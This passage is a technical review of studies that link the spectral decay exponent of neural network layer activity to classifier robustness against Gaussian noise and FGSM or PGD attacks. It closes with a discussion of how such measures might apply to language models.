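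The theorem applies to the far end of the spectrum, in the limit of infinitely many neurons. A layer of 200 ReLU units always has a finite maximum slope, whatever its α, so it can't be a fractal in the strict sense. Fast decay is also necessary but not sufficient for a smooth mapping. For example, a layer with a single unit that jumps from 0 to 1 at some boundary has only one variance, so its spectrum decays as fast as possible, but its activity is discontinuous.

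Nor does a fractal mapping have to be fragile. Tatsukawa and Teramae calculated how well an ideal observer could recover θ from the noisy activity of their model neurons. They used the Fisher information, whose inverse is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have. If the noise in the stimulus has standard deviation σ₁ and the noise in each neuron has standard deviation σ₀, it equals

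I = Z / (σ₀² + σ₁² · Z), where Z = Σ n^(2−α)

As Z grows towards infinity, I approaches its upper limit of 1/σ₁². With both kinds of noise at 0.01, the typical error is at least 0.0127 when α = 4 and at least 0.01 for any α up to 3. Below the threshold, the observer does well because the low-frequency responses are intact and carry enough information. This result assumes small random noise and an ideal observer, so it doesn't cover a deliberate attack or a classifier with fixed weights.

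Neuroscientists also disagree about the exponent. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, reanalysed the mouse recordings and concluded that the original estimation method was biased. They found that two power laws fit better than one, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques, but from only 166 neurons and with the method that Pospisil and Pillow criticise.

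### One classifier for every layer

Jiang and colleagues trained a network with eight layers, usually of 200 ReLU units each, to recognise MNIST digits. Ordinary training calculates an error at the network's output and passes it back through all the layers, a procedure called backpropagation. Here, each layer instead had its own classifier and its own error. Training a layer took four steps:

1. The layer receives an input I. For the first layer this is the 784 pixels of an image, and for every other layer it is the activity of the layer before.
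2. Each unit j adds up its weighted inputs, zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼIᵢ, and outputs yⱼ = max(0, zⱼ).
3. The layer's classifier turns these outputs into ten scores, Sₖ = ΣⱼJⱼₖyⱼ, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities Pₖ. The weights J are random numbers that never change.
4. Training adjusts the weights w to reduce the layer's own loss E.

The adjustment follows the gradient

∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = (Σₖ (Pₖ − hₖ) · Jⱼₖ) · f′(zⱼ) · Iᵢ

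where hₖ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and f′(zⱼ) is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is silent. Suppose that the image shows a 3 and the classifier gives too much probability to 8. The update then reduces the activity of units with positive connections to the score for 8. Since the classifier itself cannot change, the layer has to arrange its activity to suit the classifier's random weights.

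Jiang and colleagues chose this method partly because it is closer to biology than backpropagation, which needs an error signal from the top of the network and a memory of every layer's activity. The method also gives each layer its own accuracy, so they could compare α with accuracy at eight points in the same network.

To estimate α, Jiang and colleagues recorded each layer's activity for 3,000 images, plotted the logarithm of the variance of the n-th component against the logarithm of n, and measured the slope. They used only the first ten components, which held more than 95% of the variance. After about the tenth, the variances dropped steeply, especially in deeper layers. This is probably because there are ten digits, so each layer's error signal comes from only ten classifier outputs, but they did not test this.

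Stringer and colleagues fitted their exponent to components 11 to 500, so the two studies used the same name for exponents from different parts of the spectrum. If Pospisil and Pillow are right, an exponent fitted to the first ten components of the mouse data would be about 0.5, and the mouse's visual cortex would not be smooth by the standard of the 2020 experiment.

### Where the noise and the attacks entered

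Jiang and colleagues perturbed the input of each layer either by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε to every component or by applying FGSM with a shift of ε, using the layer's own loss. They varied ε from 0.1 to 4.0 in steps of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for MNIST, the strongest FGSM attack on the first layer shifts every pixel by four times the difference between black and white. By comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25.

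To test the deeper layers, Jiang and colleagues added the disturbance to the activity entering each layer rather than to the image. For layer 6, for example, they passed a clean digit through the first five layers and then altered the output. A real attacker can usually alter only the image, and the alteration may grow as it passes through the layers. A layer's robustness to noise in its own input is therefore no evidence that the whole network is robust to the same noise in its images.

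### Clean digits

Without any disturbance, α rose with depth, from below 1 in the first layer to clearly higher values in the deeper ones. Accuracy was highest at layer 2 and then fell slightly. Both results are averages over 50 separately trained networks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that too much smoothness harms generalisation, although the effect was small.

On clean digits, α was a poor predictor of which layer was most accurate. If accuracy fell at every layer after the second but stayed above the first layer's, the rank correlation between α and accuracy would be −0.33. According to the study's abstract, high accuracy requires relatively fast decay, but among the clean results only the step from layer 1 to layer 2 fits this.

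The rise in α with depth probably comes from training. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) found the opposite trend in random, untrained layers, where the decay becomes slightly slower from layer to layer. In the trained network, each layer takes activity that the previous layer has already organised by digit and organises it further. Variation within a digit, such as slant or thickness, would then shrink relative to differences between digits.

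### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise reduced accuracy less in the deeper layers than in the early ones. In each of the first three layers, accuracy and α fell together almost linearly as the noise increased (R² > 0.99). The slopes were 0.56, 0.86 and 1.04, so a drop of 0.1 in α accompanied a loss of about 6 percentage points of accuracy in layer 1 and about 10 in layer 3. Beyond the third layer, the relation was no longer linear. Jiang and colleagues identify a turning point near α = 1, above which α hardly changed even under strong noise.

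Jiang and colleagues interpret the turning point as the place where the activity becomes smooth, by analogy with the threshold of 1 + 2/d. The value of α at the turning point does not match this threshold well. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated d for MNIST from how quickly the distance to an image's nearest neighbours increases as more neighbours are counted. Their estimates range from 7 to 13, depending on the number of neighbours, so the threshold is between 1.15 and 1.29. Even a close match would be weak evidence, because the theorem concerns the far end of the spectrum and α here describes its beginning.

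The R² of 0.99 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each line follows one layer as ε increases, and any two quantities that fall steadily with ε will be strongly correlated. Jiang and colleagues similarly attribute the straight lines to how accuracy and α each respond to the strength of the noise.

Random noise would lower α because it adds variance in many directions at once, which flattens the spectrum. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this, with the same noise variance added in every direction. For simplicity, α is calculated from the first and tenth variances alone. Before any noise, these are 1 and 0.1 in the quiet layer, and 100 and 10 in the active layer.

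| Variance added by noise | α in the quiet layer | α in the active layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.93 |

Both layers start with the same α, so their initial smoothness by this measure can't explain why one changes much more than the other. They differ only in how large the noise is compared with the activity.

Jiang and colleagues measured α and accuracy on the same disturbed inputs, so they did not forecast accuracy. A forecast would use α measured on clean digits to predict the layer's accuracy on noisy ones. A fall in α might still be a useful sign that incoming data have deteriorated, because calculating α requires no labels. But the slope of the line differed between layers, so an operator would need labelled examples at several noise levels to estimate the loss of accuracy from a given fall in α.

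### FGSM

FGSM did much more damage than noise of the same strength. The first few layers became highly vulnerable or failed completely, while the last layers kept some of their accuracy and a relatively high α. High accuracy still tended to go with a high α, but the relation was no longer linear or even monotonic. Over part of the range, a higher α went with lower accuracy, so it was not always possible to tell from α alone whether the attack had become weaker or stronger.

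Jiang and colleagues suggest that attacked images contain variation in directions that point towards the decision boundary. This could explain how an attack can raise α. Suppose an attack adds a variance of 1 in the leading direction of the table's quiet layer and nothing in the tenth. The leading variance rises from 1 to 2, and α rises from 1.00 to 1.30. By this measure the layer has become smoother, even if the attack has moved many digits across the boundary.

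*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) offers a reason why concentrated activity might protect against noise in particular. It analyses layers whose weights strongly amplify a few directions. The signal lies mostly along those directions, whereas random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so the layer largely suppresses it. If the signal occupies 10 of 200 directions, on average only 5% of the noise's squared length falls within them. An attacker who knows the weights can aim at those 10 directions, so this protection should be much weaker against FGSM. This would explain why α and accuracy moved together under noise but not always under attack.

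### From the exponent to a number of dimensions

Jiang and colleagues also calculated how many dimensions each layer's activity occupies. They used the participation ratio D, which Chou and colleagues later applied within single classes. If N variances are all equal, D is N. If one variance is much larger than the others, D is close to 1. For variances proportional to n^(−α), the ratio is

D(α) = (Σ n^(−α))² / Σ n^(−2α)

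For 35 units and α = 1, the sum of 1/n is 4.147 and the sum of 1/n² is 1.617, so the number of dimensions D is 4.147² / 1.617, or about 10.6. For α = 2, the sum of 1/n⁴ is 1.082, so D is 1.617² / 1.082, or about 2.4. D falls quickly as α rises and depends on N mainly when α is small.

| α | D for 35 units | D for 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 21.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The measured values agreed roughly with the formula, with and without disturbance. However, Jiang and colleagues drew their theoretical curves for 35 units under Gaussian noise and 30 under FGSM, although the layers had 200. At α = 1, using the real width would have doubled the prediction. Using fewer units makes sense if the variances after the steep drop contribute almost nothing, but it means that the formula did not predict D from the layer's width and α alone.

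Where the formula holds, D and α carry the same information, so a correlation between D and robustness would not be additional evidence for the role of α. The results are also in some tension with those of Chou and colleagues, who found that networks with more effective dimensions were better at learning new classes. But Chou and colleagues measured dimensions within each class, and a layer can have few dimensions overall while keeping considerable detail about each digit. Still, the 2020 experiment does not suggest that a larger α would help with unfamiliar data.

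### Depth and the size of the activity

Even if α had come from clean digits, depth would still have confounded the comparison. The deeper layers had a larger α and were more robust, but they also differed from the early layers in everything else that changes with depth.

A layer's depth can affect how much noise reduces accuracy, even without any contribution from α. In *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026), noise in the first hidden layer reduced accuracy more than noise in the last one because it spread through more of the network before reaching the output. That explanation does not apply to the 2020 experiment, because Jiang and colleagues always passed the noise through one layer and that layer's classifier before measuring accuracy.

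The size of the activity is a more serious alternative. The layers have no constant offsets, so multiplying a layer's input by ten multiplies its scores by ten and leaves the predicted label unchanged. Noise of strength ε then affects the label only as much as noise of strength ε/10 did before. The clean α also stays the same, because every variance grows by a factor of 100. Two layers with identical α could therefore differ tenfold in how much noise they withstand.

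If activity grew with depth in this network, that alone would have made the deeper layers withstand noise better. This is an inference from the network's equations, as Jiang and colleagues do not report how large the activity was in each layer, but a related experiment makes it plausible. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) added noise to one layer at a time and recorded the noise strength at which accuracy fell halfway from its maximum to chance. Networks trained with this noise learned to produce larger activity, which made them more robust. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activity between layers, lost much of this advantage when the researchers kept the weights between −1 and 1. Jiang and colleagues did not train with noise, so their network's activity would not have grown for this reason, but it might have grown for others.

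*Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), an entry in the competition on predicting generalisation, made the noise proportional to the size of each layer's activity. The same scaling would be a simple control for the 2020 network. If its deeper layers still did better, the size of their activity could not be the explanation.

Separating α from depth requires networks that differ in α at the same depth. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 networks for the clean results and 20 for each kind of disturbance, so they could have compared the same layer across networks to see whether a larger α on clean digits went with higher accuracy under noise. Instead, they averaged over the networks. Comparing networks would also be closer to the choice a user faces, which is between networks rather than layers. Another option is to set α directly during training, as *Different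 Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022) did.

All the test digits came from MNIST, and the only changes to them were noise and FGSM. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether α predicts out-of-domain accuracy, for instance on digits from a different scanner or from writers in another country. It also did not include iterated attacks such as projected gradient descent, which can succeed where FGSM fails.

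### A comparison with backpropagation

Haiping Huang, one of the three researchers behind the 2020 experiment, returned to the question with new co-authors in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, which they revised in July 2026. As in 2020, each layer was trained separately, but the researchers added a further goal. The loss included the term

|d_between / d_within − t|

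where d_between measures the distances between the layer's responses to images of different classes, d_within measures those between responses to images of the same class, and t is a target slightly above 1. Their main network had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, and they trained it on MNIST and on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For comparison, they trained a similar network with ordinary backpropagation.

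This time the noise and the FGSM attacks altered the trained network's input. The deeper layers were again more robust than the early ones. The new method reached about the same clean accuracy as backpropagation and lost less accuracy under attack.

In both networks, the spectra followed two power laws, one for the leading components and another for the rest. In the network trained with backpropagation, the exponent of the leading components rose from layer to layer, much as α had in 2020, but the network was not robust. The researchers attribute this to slower decay further along the spectrum. If they are right, fitting α to the leading components can leave out the part of the spectrum that matters most for robustness.

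The comparison does not establish that faster decay protects a network. The new training method explicitly pulls the images in each class closer together relative to the distance between classes, which may leave more room between an image and the decision boundary. That extra room could explain the better robustness, and the faster decay could be a side effect.

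## Experiments that change smoothness directly

In Jiang and colleagues' 2020 experiment, the deeper layers had a larger spectral exponent α and withstood noise better, but their depth could have caused both. An experimenter can separate α from depth by training several copies of one network with the same layers, settings and images, and adding a penalty to the loss that pushes α towards a different value in each copy. Differences between the copies then cannot be due to depth or training data, which all the copies share.

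Such a comparison still tests the penalty rather than α alone. Training can usually reduce a penalty by changing the weights in many different ways. Suppose that the variance of a layer's activity is 1 in the widest direction and 0.1 in the tenth, which corresponds to α = 1. To reach α = 2, the ratio between them has to rise from 10 to 100. Training could lower the tenth variance to 0.01, which makes the layer less sensitive in a minor direction, or raise the first to 10, which makes it more sensitive in the main one. Both changes give α = 2, but they could have opposite effects on robustness.

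The same difficulty arises in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), which studies networks that start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data. The researchers changed a hidden layer's activity during training by mixing the responses to different examples. They acknowledge side effects that they did not measure, such as altered gradients, and describe their evidence as "interventional" rather than "causal". In their view, a fully causal claim would require randomised changes and control over everything else that affects training, a standard that the experiments on α do not meet either.

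### Forcing a 1/n spectrum

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, trained networks to have the 1/n spectrum that Stringer and colleagues had reported in the visual cortex of mice. For a layer of N units, their penalty was

(β/N) · Σ [(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1)]

where λₙ is the n-th variance, γₙ is its target and β is the strength of the penalty. The sum starts at n = 10, because the mouse data followed a power law from about there, and the targets are scaled so that γ₁₀ equals λ₁₀. If λ₁₀ is 0.1, for example, the target for n = 20 is 0.05. A variance of 0.1 at that point is twice the target and adds 2 to the sum. A variance of 0.025 is half the target and adds only 0.25. The penalty is therefore harsher on a spectrum that decays too slowly than on one that decays too fast.

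They chose α = 1 because they assumed that MNIST digits vary along so many dimensions, d, that the threshold for a smooth code, 1 + 2/d, is close to 1. Later estimates by Pope and colleagues put the threshold somewhat higher, so the target was probably slightly too low for a smooth code.

The simplest network had one hidden layer of 2,000 units. With the penalty, its spectrum followed 1/n closely from the tenth component on, and the network was much more robust than an ordinary one to both FGSM and 40 steps of projected gradient descent. Nassar and colleagues show the size of the gain only in graphs. They describe it as nowhere near the state of the art, but point out that they trained the network without adversarial examples. Each result covers three random seeds, and the main graphs show the best of three values of β, which favours the penalty somewhat.

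In deeper networks, the effect depended on which layers had the penalty. Nassar and colleagues trained a dense network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They also trained a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer.

| Layers with the penalty | Dense network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
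| Last hidden layer only | No gain in robustness | More robust |
| All hidden layers | More robust | More robust, by about as much as with the last layer only |

A 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer was therefore not enough to make the dense network robust. Measuring α only in that layer would have shown a difference between two networks that were equally easy to attack.

Nassar and colleagues also whitened the dense network's second hidden layer, rescaling its activity so that the variance was the same in every direction (α = 0). The network became less robust, and forcing a 1/n spectrum on the next layer did not restore its robustness. This agrees with the idea that a very flat spectrum is harmful, although whitening also amplifies any weak and noisy variation in the layer.

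The result for the one-layer network is hard to reconcile with the 2020 correlation. The penalty gave that network a much higher effective dimension than the ordinary network, so its variance was spread over more directions. If concentrating activity in a few directions protects a network, spreading the variance should have made this one more fragile. The two experiments also dealt with almost entirely different parts of the spectrum. Jiang and colleagues fitted α to components 1 to 10, while Nassar and colleagues constrained only the components from 10 onwards, so their penalty could have left the α of the 2020 experiment unchanged.

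### Trying a range of exponents

Nassar and colleagues tried only one exponent, so their results cannot show whether another would have worked better. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues addressed this in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*. They estimated α by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the variances over the range where the plot looked linear, and added to the loss

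β · |α − α_target|

With α = 1.2 and a target of 3, the penalty is 0.18 at the weaker of their two main strengths (β = 0.1) and 1.8 at the stronger (β = 1). Because the penalty uses the absolute difference, it pushes α equally hard however far α is from the target. It constrains only the slope of the fitted line, whereas Nassar and colleagues' penalty constrains each variance separately.

The networks resembled those in the earlier study. One dense network had a single hidden layer of 2,000 units, and another had three layers of 1,000 units each. The convolutional network had two layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and the researchers trained it separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attacked every network with FGSM and with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, at a strength ε that roughly halved its accuracy. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

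| Network and data | Attack strength ε | α with the best clean accuracy | α with the best robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one hidden layer, MNIST | 0.05 | About 3 | Higher values better |
| Dense, three hidden layers, MNIST | 0.05 | Between 2 and 3 | About 2 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.1 | Lower values, without a clear peak | No clear peak |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Below 1 | About 3 |

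The dense networks were most robust with exponents (α) of around 2 to 3, well above the value of 1 seen in mice. Clean accuracy hardly depended on α, and in the one-layer network it stayed between 93% and 95%. The strong penalty made that network more robust, but only the weak penalty ever made it more accurate than an ordinary network.

On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was most accurate on clean photographs when the exponent α was below 1 and most robust when α was around 3. Anyone ranking such networks by α would therefore have to choose between predicting accuracy and predicting robustness, because the networks that did better on one would tend to do worse on the other.

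The one-layer network also provides a partial check on whether the penalty has side effects. When the weak penalty left α at the value an ordinary network reaches by itself, the two networks were equally robust, so the penalty seems to have had no effect apart from changing α. But this is an easy check to pass, because a penalty has little to change when its target is the network's natural exponent. At the same final α, networks trained with the strong penalty were generally more robust than those trained with the weak one, so something other than the final value of α probably contributed. Timing is one candidate, since α reached its target earlier in training under the strong penalty.

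Gerum and colleagues, like Nassar and colleagues, made a one-layer network more robust, but one group did so by concentrating the network's activity and the other by spreading it out. The networks differed in their activation functions and in their use of batch normalisation, and the penalties acted on different parts of the spectrum. Gerum and colleagues did not test the earlier penalty alongside their own, so it is unclear which of these differences matters.

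### Cause or by-product

Ghosh and colleagues had measured α in networks trained without a spectral penalty and found that the most accurate ones had an α near 1. Gerum and colleagues, however, found that pushing α towards 1 did not reliably make networks more accurate, and that dense networks did better at higher values.

Gerum and colleagues suggest that networks that learn a task well may settle near α = 1 as a result of learning it, without α contributing to their success. This would explain both findings. An α near 1 could still help someone choose among networks, as long as none were trained to have that value. A spectral penalty can produce an α near 1 without good training, so α loses its value as a predictor once developers add one.

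Robustness can also influence the spectrum. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that networks more robust to attack had spectra closer to that of macaque V1. If training against attacks changes the spectrum, α and robustness will be correlated across a pool of networks even if setting α directly has no effect on robustness.

For dense networks on MNIST, the experiments support a causal role for the spectrum, since penalties on it changed robustness while the architecture and data stayed the same. The support is weaker for convolutional networks, because the strong penalty of Gerum and colleagues improved robustness on MNIST only against projected gradient descent.

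### Training on distances between classes

In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues set a target for the ratio of between-class to within-class distances, rather than for α. Each layer's loss combines the usual classification loss with the distance term, which pushes the ratio towards that target. If the average squared distance is 130 between classes and 100 within them, the ratio is 1.3, so with a target of 1.1 the distance term is 0.2.

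The researchers train the network one layer of 1,000 units at a time, freezing each layer before training the next. As in 2020, each layer has its own classifier with fixed random weights, but here the researchers discard that classifier once the layer is trained and put a single trained classifier on top of the finished layers.

In a wide layer, a target only slightly above 1 can be enough to separate the classes. Let σ² be the total variance of the responses within each class, and D the distance between the centres of two classes. The mean squared distance is then 2σ² between two responses from the same class and 2σ² + D² between two from different classes. A ratio of 1.1 requires D² = 0.2σ². If the variation within each class is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, its standard deviation along the line between the centres is σ/√1000, so the centres are about 14 standard deviations apart.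 If the same variation is spread evenly over only 10 directions, including this line, the centres are only 1.4 standard deviations apart and the classes overlap.

The space between classes depends on both the ratio and how the variation within each class is spread across directions. At a fixed ratio, concentrating that variation in a few directions can reduce the space. Faster decay alone therefore does not guarantee the robustness that Ren and colleagues found.

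Ren and colleagues repeated their FGSM and noise tests over ten training runs and summarised robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength. Their network differed from the one trained with ordinary backpropagation in both its distance term and its layer-by-layer training. Testing a network trained layer by layer without the distance term would help to show which difference mattered. Ren and colleagues also note that adding adversarial examples to ordinary training can improve robustness, but requires extra computation and lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

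The ordinary network is more informative for judging α. Its spectrum followed a broken power law, with one exponent for the leading components and another for the rest. The network was fragile even though its leading exponent rose, which should have meant smoother layers according to the 2020 reasoning. Ren and colleagues attribute this fragility to slower decay in the remaining components.

### What ten components leave out

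Jiang and colleagues reasonably fitted α to the first ten components because these held more than 95% of the variance, but share of variance is a poor measure of how fast the activity changes with the input. In Tatsukawa and Teramae's model, for example, the n-th component has frequency n, so it adds n² times its variance to the squared slope.

In two invented layers, the first ten variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. The remaining variances are zero in layer A, while layer B has 90 more components, each with a variance of 0.001.

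| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| α from the first ten components | 1 | 1 |
| Share of variance in the first ten components | 100% | 97% |
| Squared slope from the first ten components | 55 | 55 |
| Squared slope from the other components | 0 | 338 |
| Total squared slope | 55 | 393 |

The two layers have the same α, and ten components account for almost all of the variance in both. But layer B's squared slope is seven times layer A's, and 86% of it comes from components outside the fit. In real layers, frequencies don't match up with components this neatly, but components with small variance can make a layer sensitive in the same way. An attacker searching for the most damaging direction has no reason to prefer one with large variance.

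Pospisil and Pillow's reanalysis found that the mouse spectrum is also a broken power law, decaying slowly over the first ten components and faster after them, and the published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), retains this finding. The number of dimensions in such a spectrum depends on the measure used. In the mouse data, the participation ratio is 1.68 times what a single 1/n law would give, which suggests more dimensions. But only 357 components are needed to reach 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under the 1/n law, which suggests fewer. The slow early decay raises the participation ratio by making the ten leading variances more equal, while the fast later decay reduces the number of further components needed to reach 75%.

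There is also a theoretical reason to expect more than one exponent. Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations*, solved the training of a very wide two-layer linear network exactly. The variances of its inputs fall with an exponent a, and the strength of the pattern it has to learn falls with an exponent b. Before training, the hidden layer's spectrum has the exponent a. During training, the exponent at any given component can approach four values:

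| State of the component | Exponent | With a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Little changed by learning | a | 1 |
| In the early stages of learning | 3a + b | 4 |
| Learned, mainly through the first layer | a + b | 2 |
| Learned through both layers | a + b/2 | 1.5 |

The leading components learn first, so different parts of the spectrum can have different exponents at the same time. With a = b = 1, a researcher could measure an exponent anywhere from 1 to 4 in the same network, depending on which components the fit includes and when training stops. The exponent at a single component rises and then falls, so a larger value doesn't always mean more training. If the network's internal activity barely changes during training, as happens in some networks, the exponent stays at a. Nakamuta and Teramae found similar changes in simulations of nonlinear networks.

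Their main results assume as many outputs as inputs. According to their equations, a network with ten outputs could learn along at most ten components, and the rest would keep the spectrum of the input. This fits the idea that the ten digit classes caused the steep drop near the tenth component in the 2020 experiment, though a linear model is only a rough guide to a network of ReLU units. If so, a fit to ten components would mostly describe the task, and the remaining components would reflect the layer's input.

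Studies would be more informative if they reported separate exponents for the leading and later components, along with the range of each fit and the stage of training. Variance alone is not enough to choose the range, because much of layer B's slope comes from components that account for only 3% of its variance.

### Penalising the slope itself

For comparison, Nassar and colleagues penalised the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which directly discourages small input changes from causing large output changes, without constraining the spectrum. These networks were more robust to attacks than those trained with the spectral penalty, although their spectra did not follow 1/n. A 1/n spectrum is therefore not necessary for robustness, and the dense network showed that having one in the last layer is not sufficient either.

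The gradient penalty's advantage shrank under random noise, and the convolutional networks with the spectral penalty did better than the other convolutional networks. This matches the 2020 experiment, where α followed accuracy closely under noise but much less closely under FGSM.

Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, also penalised the rate of change, but through the weights. "Spectral" has another meaning here. It refers to the largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Their starting point is a version of the m/L guarantee for the features, meaning the activity of the last hidden layer:

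distance to an error in the input ≥ distance to an error in the features / largest stretch

If the features are 3 units from the decision boundary and the hidden layers stretch small changes by at most 10 near the input, no change shorter than 0.3 can cause an error. Calculating the largest stretch around every image is expensive, so Yang and colleagues instead penalise

(γ/2) · Σ σ²

where σ is the largest singular value of each hidden layer's weights and γ is the strength of the penalty. They leave out the final layer, which turns features into scores.

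The penalty omits the final layer because of the problem of scale. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and a final layer, both with a largest singular value of 4. Dividing the final weights by four lowers the sum of the squares of these two values from 32 to 17, but it only divides all the scores by four. Every label stays the same (if the scores have no constant offsets), and so does the distance to the nearest error. In a small test problem, a penalty that included the final layer mostly shrank that layer and hardly moved the decision boundary. Omitting the layer doesn't remove the problem completely, because a network can also shrink its features and enlarge its final weights to compensate.

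Yang and colleagues measured the distance to an error directly, using an attack that needs only the network's predicted labels and searches for the smallest Euclidean change to an input that changes its label. They tested networks with a single hidden layer of 2,000 units on 1,000 MNIST test images. Their penalty, which leaves out the final layer, increased the average distance more than a version that includes it, and reduced clean accuracy less. They then discarded the final layer and trained a new one on the fixed features. The resulting network was still more robust than one trained without the penalty, and its clean accuracy was no longer reduced.

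This experiment supports the m/L account better than the α experiments support the α account, because the researchers lowered a quantity in a proven bound and the distance in that bound increased. However, they did not test whether the largest singular values could rank networks trained in other ways, so the experiment does not test prediction.

### Small networks and weak attacks

All the networks in the α experiments are small by today's standards. Nassar and colleagues used only MNIST, and Gerum and colleagues left dense networks out of their CIFAR-10 test because accuracy was too low. They caution that larger networks and other architectures may have different optimal exponents.

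The attacks were also mild. On CIFAR-10, an attack strength (ε) of 0.01, about a third of the commonly used 8/255, halved the network's accuracy. On MNIST, halving accuracy took an ε of 0.05 for the dense networks and 0.1 for the convolutional one. Changing the architecture thus doubled the ε needed to halve accuracy, which is a useful comparison for any gain from a penalty.

Projected gradient descent, the iterated attack, normally moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, but Nassar et al. and Gerum et al. both print a version that moves each pixel by 0.01 times the gradient. If their code follows the printed formula, the attack weakens when the gradient is small. For example, if the gradient at a pixel stays at 0.05, 40 steps move that pixel by only 0.02, when the limit is 0.05. The usual version, with a fixed step of 0.01, would reach the limit in five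 steps.

A penalty that shrinks the gradients would then make a network look more robust to this attack even if the nearest error were no farther away. This could explain why the strong penalty helped the convolutional network on MNIST against the iterated attack but not against FGSM, which is normally the weaker attack. It cannot explain why the dense networks improved under FGSM, because FGSM ignores the size of the gradient. Ren and colleagues used no iterated attack in their main tests, so their network might also fail against one.

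These experiments changed smoothness and then measured accuracy on familiar kinds of images, with or without an attack. None tested accuracy on data from a new source. Gerum and colleagues speculate that the brain may need high-dimensional activity because it handles many tasks and many kinds of image, while a network that only sorts digits can manage with a few relevant features. If they are right, a penalty that pushes α up to 3 could protect a network on its own task but leave it less able to handle unfamiliar images. The results of Chou and colleagues are consistent with this, since networks with more effective dimensions in each class were better at learning new classes.

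## Why the evidence is limited to classifiers, and what exists for language models

The experiments above tested networks that choose from a fixed list of labels, and most of the measures depend on that list. Neighborhood invariance counts identical labels, effective invariance uses the confidence of the top class, and the m/L guarantee requires a gap between the top score and the others. Ng and colleagues applied neighborhood invariance to text, but only in tasks with a few possible labels, and ODP-Bench has no text scores.

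A written reply doesn't come from a fixed set of labels. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of France in ten slightly different ways, and it answers Paris every time but words each sentence differently. If every distinct sentence counts as a label, the neighborhood invariance is 0.1, the lowest possible score for ten versions of the question.

Anyone who can record the activity of a language model's layers could compute the spectral exponent α. But all the evidence linking α to errors comes from classifiers, such as the ten-output classifiers that Jiang and colleagues attached to each layer. Those ten outputs may also explain why the spectrum dropped steeply after about the tenth component. A language model has tens of thousands of possible outputs, one for each token (a word or part of a word), so there is no reason to expect a drop in the same place, and researchers would have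 to decide again which components to fit.

### What can replace the label

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, so a single step is a classification. But whether a reply is right depends on all the steps together, so researchers replace the label with a distance, either between probability distributions or between meanings.

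For two distributions p and q, a common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

where m is the average of p and q. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Deng and colleagues found that it predicted the accuracy of image classifiers much less reliably than effective invariance did, which is not encouraging for its use on text.

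Averaging the divergence over a reply also gives every token the same weight. Suppose a reply has 20 tokens, and an edit to the question completely changes the model's choice of one token, from "17" to "7". The average divergence is only 0.05, although the model now gives a different answer.

Distances between meanings avoid this problem but usually require a second model, whose mistakes then affect the score. The second model can classify two replies as equivalent or not, or convert each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that replies with similar meanings lie close together. *HalluGuard* (2026), which derives a bound on the risk of false statements, uses the average embedding of a model's possible replies and assumes that this average changes smoothly under small disturbances. Averaging makes the assumption more plausible. If a model has two possible replies with embeddings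 0 and 1, and the probability of the second rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the average also rises from 0.30 to 0.35, whereas switching from one reply to the other changes the embedding by 1. The proof assumes smoothness and does not measure it to predict errors.

### When the answer should change

Less sensitivity is not always better, because some small changes to a question should change the answer. For example, in the question "Maria had 12 pens and bought 5. How many does she have now?", replacing "bought" with "purchased" should leave the answer at 17, but replacing it with "lost" should change it to 7. The table shows three invented models.

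| Model | "bought" | "purchased" | "lost" | Correct answers | Edits that leave the answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 17 | 7 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| B | 17 | 17 | 17 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| C | 17 | 7 | 17 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

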